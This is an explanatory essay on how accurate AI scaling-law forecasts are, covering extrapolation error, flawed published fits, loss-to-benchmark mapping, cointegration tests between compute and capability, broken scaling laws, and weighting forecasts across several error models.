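Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the measured losses, especially those at the ends of the fitted range. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows this by writing the forecast as a weighted sum of the measurements. Suppose the loss floor is known and a developer trains five models, increasing compute tenfold each time from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. In a forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1% error in the largest model's reducible loss shifts the result by 1.2%, while the same error in the middle model shifts it by 0.2%. If all five errors are independent and equally large, the forecast's standard error is 1.6 times that of a single run, rising to 2.6 times for a forecast at 10²⁸ FLOP. The error grows with the logarithm of the extrapolation distance, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also notes.

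The floor is also uncertain, and this matters more as models grow because the reducible loss shrinks. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for the floor, and their coefficients imply a reducible loss of only 0.06 at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Published intervals can also be wrong because of ordinary fitting mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated how fast the best model size grows with compute, and reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own 80% interval was about 50 times wider. One of the original authors explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop too early, so the bootstrap estimates barely moved from their starting values. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing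 Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the published chart and also found that the interval should be more than 40 times wider. Neither check overturned the advice to scale model size and data equally.

Even when the fitting code is correct, many different curves can fit the data. A curve with a low floor and a small exponent may fit the observed losses almost as well as one with a high floor and a large exponent, but the two separate when extrapolated. Mlodozeniec and Frei searched four published sets of training runs for curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure, then extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the extreme curves by a factor of 14 in one dataset and 146 in another. Part of this range arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But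 in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

### Predictions of larger runs

Despite this ambiguity, some recent forecasts of loss have been very accurate. Marin, an open research project, registered a forecast for the largest of its Delphi language models before training it with 10²³ FLOP. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's page about another Delphi model, making the forecast took 300 times less compute than the training run, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a similar result for models of particle-physics data. A law fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP predicted the losses of five later models to within 0.7%, although these models used up to 113 times as much compute.

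These percentages make the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because most of the loss is irreducible. With Besiroglu's coefficients, an error of 0.2% in the total loss at 10²³ FLOP is about 2% of the reducible loss, which is equivalent to a change of about 11% in compute. That is still an excellent forecast. An error of 2.3% would be equivalent to changing compute by a factor of about three.

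The choice of formula can greatly affect the accuracy of an extrapolation. *Skaling* (2026) compares several laws on 112 expensive runs after fitting them only to cheaper ones. The best general law had an average error of 0.6%, and the error of Hoffmann's formula was 3.9 times as large. Researchers have more reason to publish a successful forecast than a failed one, so a forecast registered in advance, like Delphi's, is better evidence than a close match reported afterwards.

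### From loss to benchmark scores

People usually forecast loss to predict how well a model will perform on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with lower loss on only 18 of them. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped suddenly. The pattern for a single task could also change with the experimental set-up. For example, one common-sense test had an irregular trend in one study and a regular one in another that used more answer choices.

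Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks. When they predicted accuracy directly from compute, the average relative error on larger models was 2.0%. When they predicted the loss first and then converted it to accuracy, the errors were 6.4% to 6.7%. They attribute the larger errors to compounding between the two steps.

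The two results are compatible because Krajewski and colleagues had three advantages that a forecaster looking five years ahead lacks. They used one training method, left out scores close to random guessing when they fitted the law, and predicted scores only for models with at most 6.7 times as much compute.

Scores near random guessing are especially hard to extrapolate. Marin reports that accuracy on its benchmarks stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, even while the probability the models assign to correct answers rises smoothly. Marin therefore forecasts this probability first, then uses results from other developers' models to convert it into accuracy.

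### Following an error from compute to capability

Using a scaling law to forecast when AI will reach a given capability also requires a projection of compute over time and an estimate of how capability depends on loss. According to Convergence Analysis, Epoch AI used scaling laws this way in February 2023 to predict when AI would reach human-level performance.

Suppose compute turns out to be a tenth of what was expected. If α is 0.05, the reducible loss is 10^0.05 ≈ 1.12 times the forecast, or about 12% higher. If α is 0.18, it is about 50% higher.

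The map to benchmark scores can turn a small change in loss into a large one. Let R be the reducible loss and p the score, and suppose that:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = c − κ ln R

If κ is 20 and α is 0.05, the tenfold shortfall in compute reduces a forecast score of 50% to 9%. If κ is 5, with the same α, the score falls only to 36%. The product ακ determines how much capability changes with compute, so extra compute can matter even when α is small, provided the map is steep.

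Now let k be the gain in capability for each unit of ln C, and suppose that this gain is constant. If ln C grows by b a year, capability should rise by kbh over h years. Three kinds of error affect this forecast:

- **Compute.** The forecast-error formula from the cost data gives a standard error of σ√(h + h²/m), where σ is the volatility and m is the number of past yearly changes.
- **Slope.** If k is wrong by 20%, so is all the expected progress, and the error grows in proportion to h.
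- **Map.** A particular model may do better or worse than its compute implies. If this gap tends to close, its typical size does not grow with the horizon.

The table gives each error in years of expected progress. It assumes fivefold yearly growth in compute, a volatility of 0.5, six past changes, a 20% standard error in the slope, and a map error equivalent to a factor of 2.7 in compute. The total assumes the errors are independent.

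| Years ahead | Compute | Slope | Map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

The map is the largest source of error at first because a year of progress is small compared with the differences between models. Over long horizons, the largest error comes from whichever rate has the greater percentage uncertainty. Here the standard error is 20% for the slope and about 13% for the growth rate of compute, so the slope contributes the most error after about five years. If experiments reduced the slope's standard error to 10%, the growth rate of compute would contribute the most instead.

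This calculation leaves out better training methods. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. On a natural log scale, that adds 1.79 a year, compared with 1.61 from fivefold growth in compute. More than half of the progress would then come from better methods, which a scaling law holds fixed, so the forecaster has to extrapolate that part as an ordinary time trend.

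### Do compute and capability share a lasting relation?

Compute and capability have both risen, so a close fit between them may be spurious. In 1987, Robert Engle and Clive Granger published a test for a real long-run relation, called cointegration. Two series with unit roots are cointegrated if some weighted combination of them is stationary, which means they don't drift apart even though each can drift indefinitely.

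Let y(t) be capability and x(t) the logarithm of compute. The test has three steps:

1. Check that both series behave like random walks.
2. Fit y(t) = a + kx(t) + u(t) by least squares.
3. Run a Dickey-Fuller test on the residuals u(t). If it rejects a unit root, the series are cointegrated.

The last step needs stricter thresholds than usual, because fitting k by least squares already keeps the residuals small. In a long sample with a time trend in the regression, the 5% threshold is −3.78, compared with −3.41 for a single series.

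Engle and Granger also showed that cointegrated series follow an error-correction model, for example:

Δy(t) = c + kΔx(t) − λu(t−1) + e(t)

Here λ is the share of last period's gap that closes this period. If capability is higher than compute implies, it tends to grow more slowly until the gap closes.

In the table above, the map error stays at 0.6 years only if capability and compute are cointegrated. If the gap between them instead followed a random walk with yearly shocks of that size, the error would reach 1.4 years at a five-year horizon and become the largest of the three.

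Better training methods make it hard to interpret a test for cointegration between compute and capability. Suppose capability depends on ln C + ln S, where C is compute and S is the efficiency of those methods. Nobody observes S directly, so part of it ends up in the residual. If ln S is a random walk, the residual has a unit root and the test should find no cointegration, even though more compute does improve models.

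If efficiency instead grows at a steady rate, an analyst can add a time trend to the regression. But frontier compute has also grown at a fairly steady rate, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the date. Leaving out the time trend overstates the effect of compute. With Epoch AI's growth rates, the estimate of k would be 2.1 times its true value. If growth in compute then fell from 5× to 2.5× a year, the analyst would expect capability to improve at 57% of the old rate, when the correct figure would be 80% if efficiency kept growing at the same rate. The true figure may lie between the two, because developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

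The capability records are too short for this test to have much power. Controlled experiments are a better way to estimate k, because researchers can vary compute while keeping the method the same.

### Breaks along the compute axis

A scaling law can change slope at some level of compute, just as a trend can at some date. For a curve with one break, Caballero and colleagues use this formula:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

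Here y is a measure such as error rate, x is the scale and a is the limit. On a log-log chart of y − a against x, the slope is −c₀ when x is well below d and −(c₀ + c₁) when x is well above it. The larger f is, the wider the range of x over which the slope changes. Each further break adds another factor in square brackets.

Caballero and colleagues tested their formula against four simpler ones. It gave the most accurate extrapolation on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. But a more flexible formula is not always more accurate. In a comparison by Krajewski and colleagues, a one-break curve had an average error of 2.7%, compared with 2.0% for their simpler law.

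No formula can reliably predict a sharp break from data that end well before it. Caballero and colleagues showed this with a small model that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only when their data included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation with no noise, they needed data up to 415 examples, so more runs at smaller scales would not have helped.

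Developers who can afford to train a larger model can look for such a break, but nobody can observe next year's data early. On a chart against time, the date of the break depends on how fast compute grows. If a break lay at 100 times today's compute and compute grew fivefold a year, developers would reach it in 2.9 years. With the same uncertainty about compute as in the table, the 90% interval is about 1.8 to 3.9 years.

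### How much a known mechanism adds

The best argument for trusting a scaling law more than a trend line is that researchers can test it repeatedly. A developer can train hundreds of small models, register a forecast for a larger one and compare it with the result. A scaling law can also help predict what happens when conditions change. Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend to October 2028 and predicted a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called the forecast naive, partly because it ignores what drives the trend. If chip supply slowed the growth of compute, a forecaster with only that trend would not know how far to lower the estimate.

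Scaling-law experiments test one training method at a time, while developers keep changing theirs. A law fitted to ordinary language-model training in 2023 would not have included the gains from reasoning models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models because different conditions can give different slopes. Outsiders often do not know how much compute the largest models used, so they may apply even a correct law to the wrong figure.

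We can be considerably more confident in a scaling law than in a time trend when predicting the loss of a developer's next model, if that model is trained by a familiar method. The advantage is probably modest when predicting the capability of the best model in five years, because that also depends on future compute and methods. A scaling law is still useful over that period, mainly for working out how to adjust the forecast if compute growth changes.

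### Stating a forecast

Since short series rarely show which kind of trend produced them, a forecaster can weight several error models and combine their predictions. The following example does this for frontier training compute, expressed as a multiple of today's level. All three models assume that yearly growth typically differs from its average by 0.5 on the log scale. The slower rate of 3.2× is Epoch AI's estimate for growth once training runs can't be extended any further.

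| Error model | Weight | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed path, 5× a year | 20% | 2.3× to 11× | 50× to 310× | 1,100× to 9,200× |
| Random walk, 5× a year | 50% | 2.1× to 12× | 22× to 720× | 260× to 38,000× |
| Random walk, slowing to 3.2× a year now | 30% | 1.3× to 7.8× | 6× to 190× | 28× to 4,000× |
| Combined 90% interval | | 1.7× to 11× | 11× to 500× | 70× to 22,000× |

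The combined interval comes from mixing the three probability distributions. Averaging the ends of their intervals would generally give the wrong answer. The upper end of the combined interval is 6 times the lower end after one year and about 300 times after five.

To forecast capability, the analyst can simulate the whole chain many times. Each simulation picks an error model according to its weight, then draws a path for compute, a path for training efficiency, a slope and a map error. The middle 90% of the results is the forecast interval. Drawing a scaling law's slope and floor together helps, because a fit with a lower floor usually has a smaller exponent.

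The weights are largely a matter of judgement, so a forecaster should publish them along with the interval for each model. Readers who disagree can then substitute their own. The forecaster should update the weights as new data arrive, in proportion to how well each model predicted the data. If the compute record did not rise at all next year, and shocks were normally distributed, the weight on the slowdown would increase from 30% to about 82%. An analyst who suspected that developers had merely stopped disclosing their largest runs should increase that weight much less.
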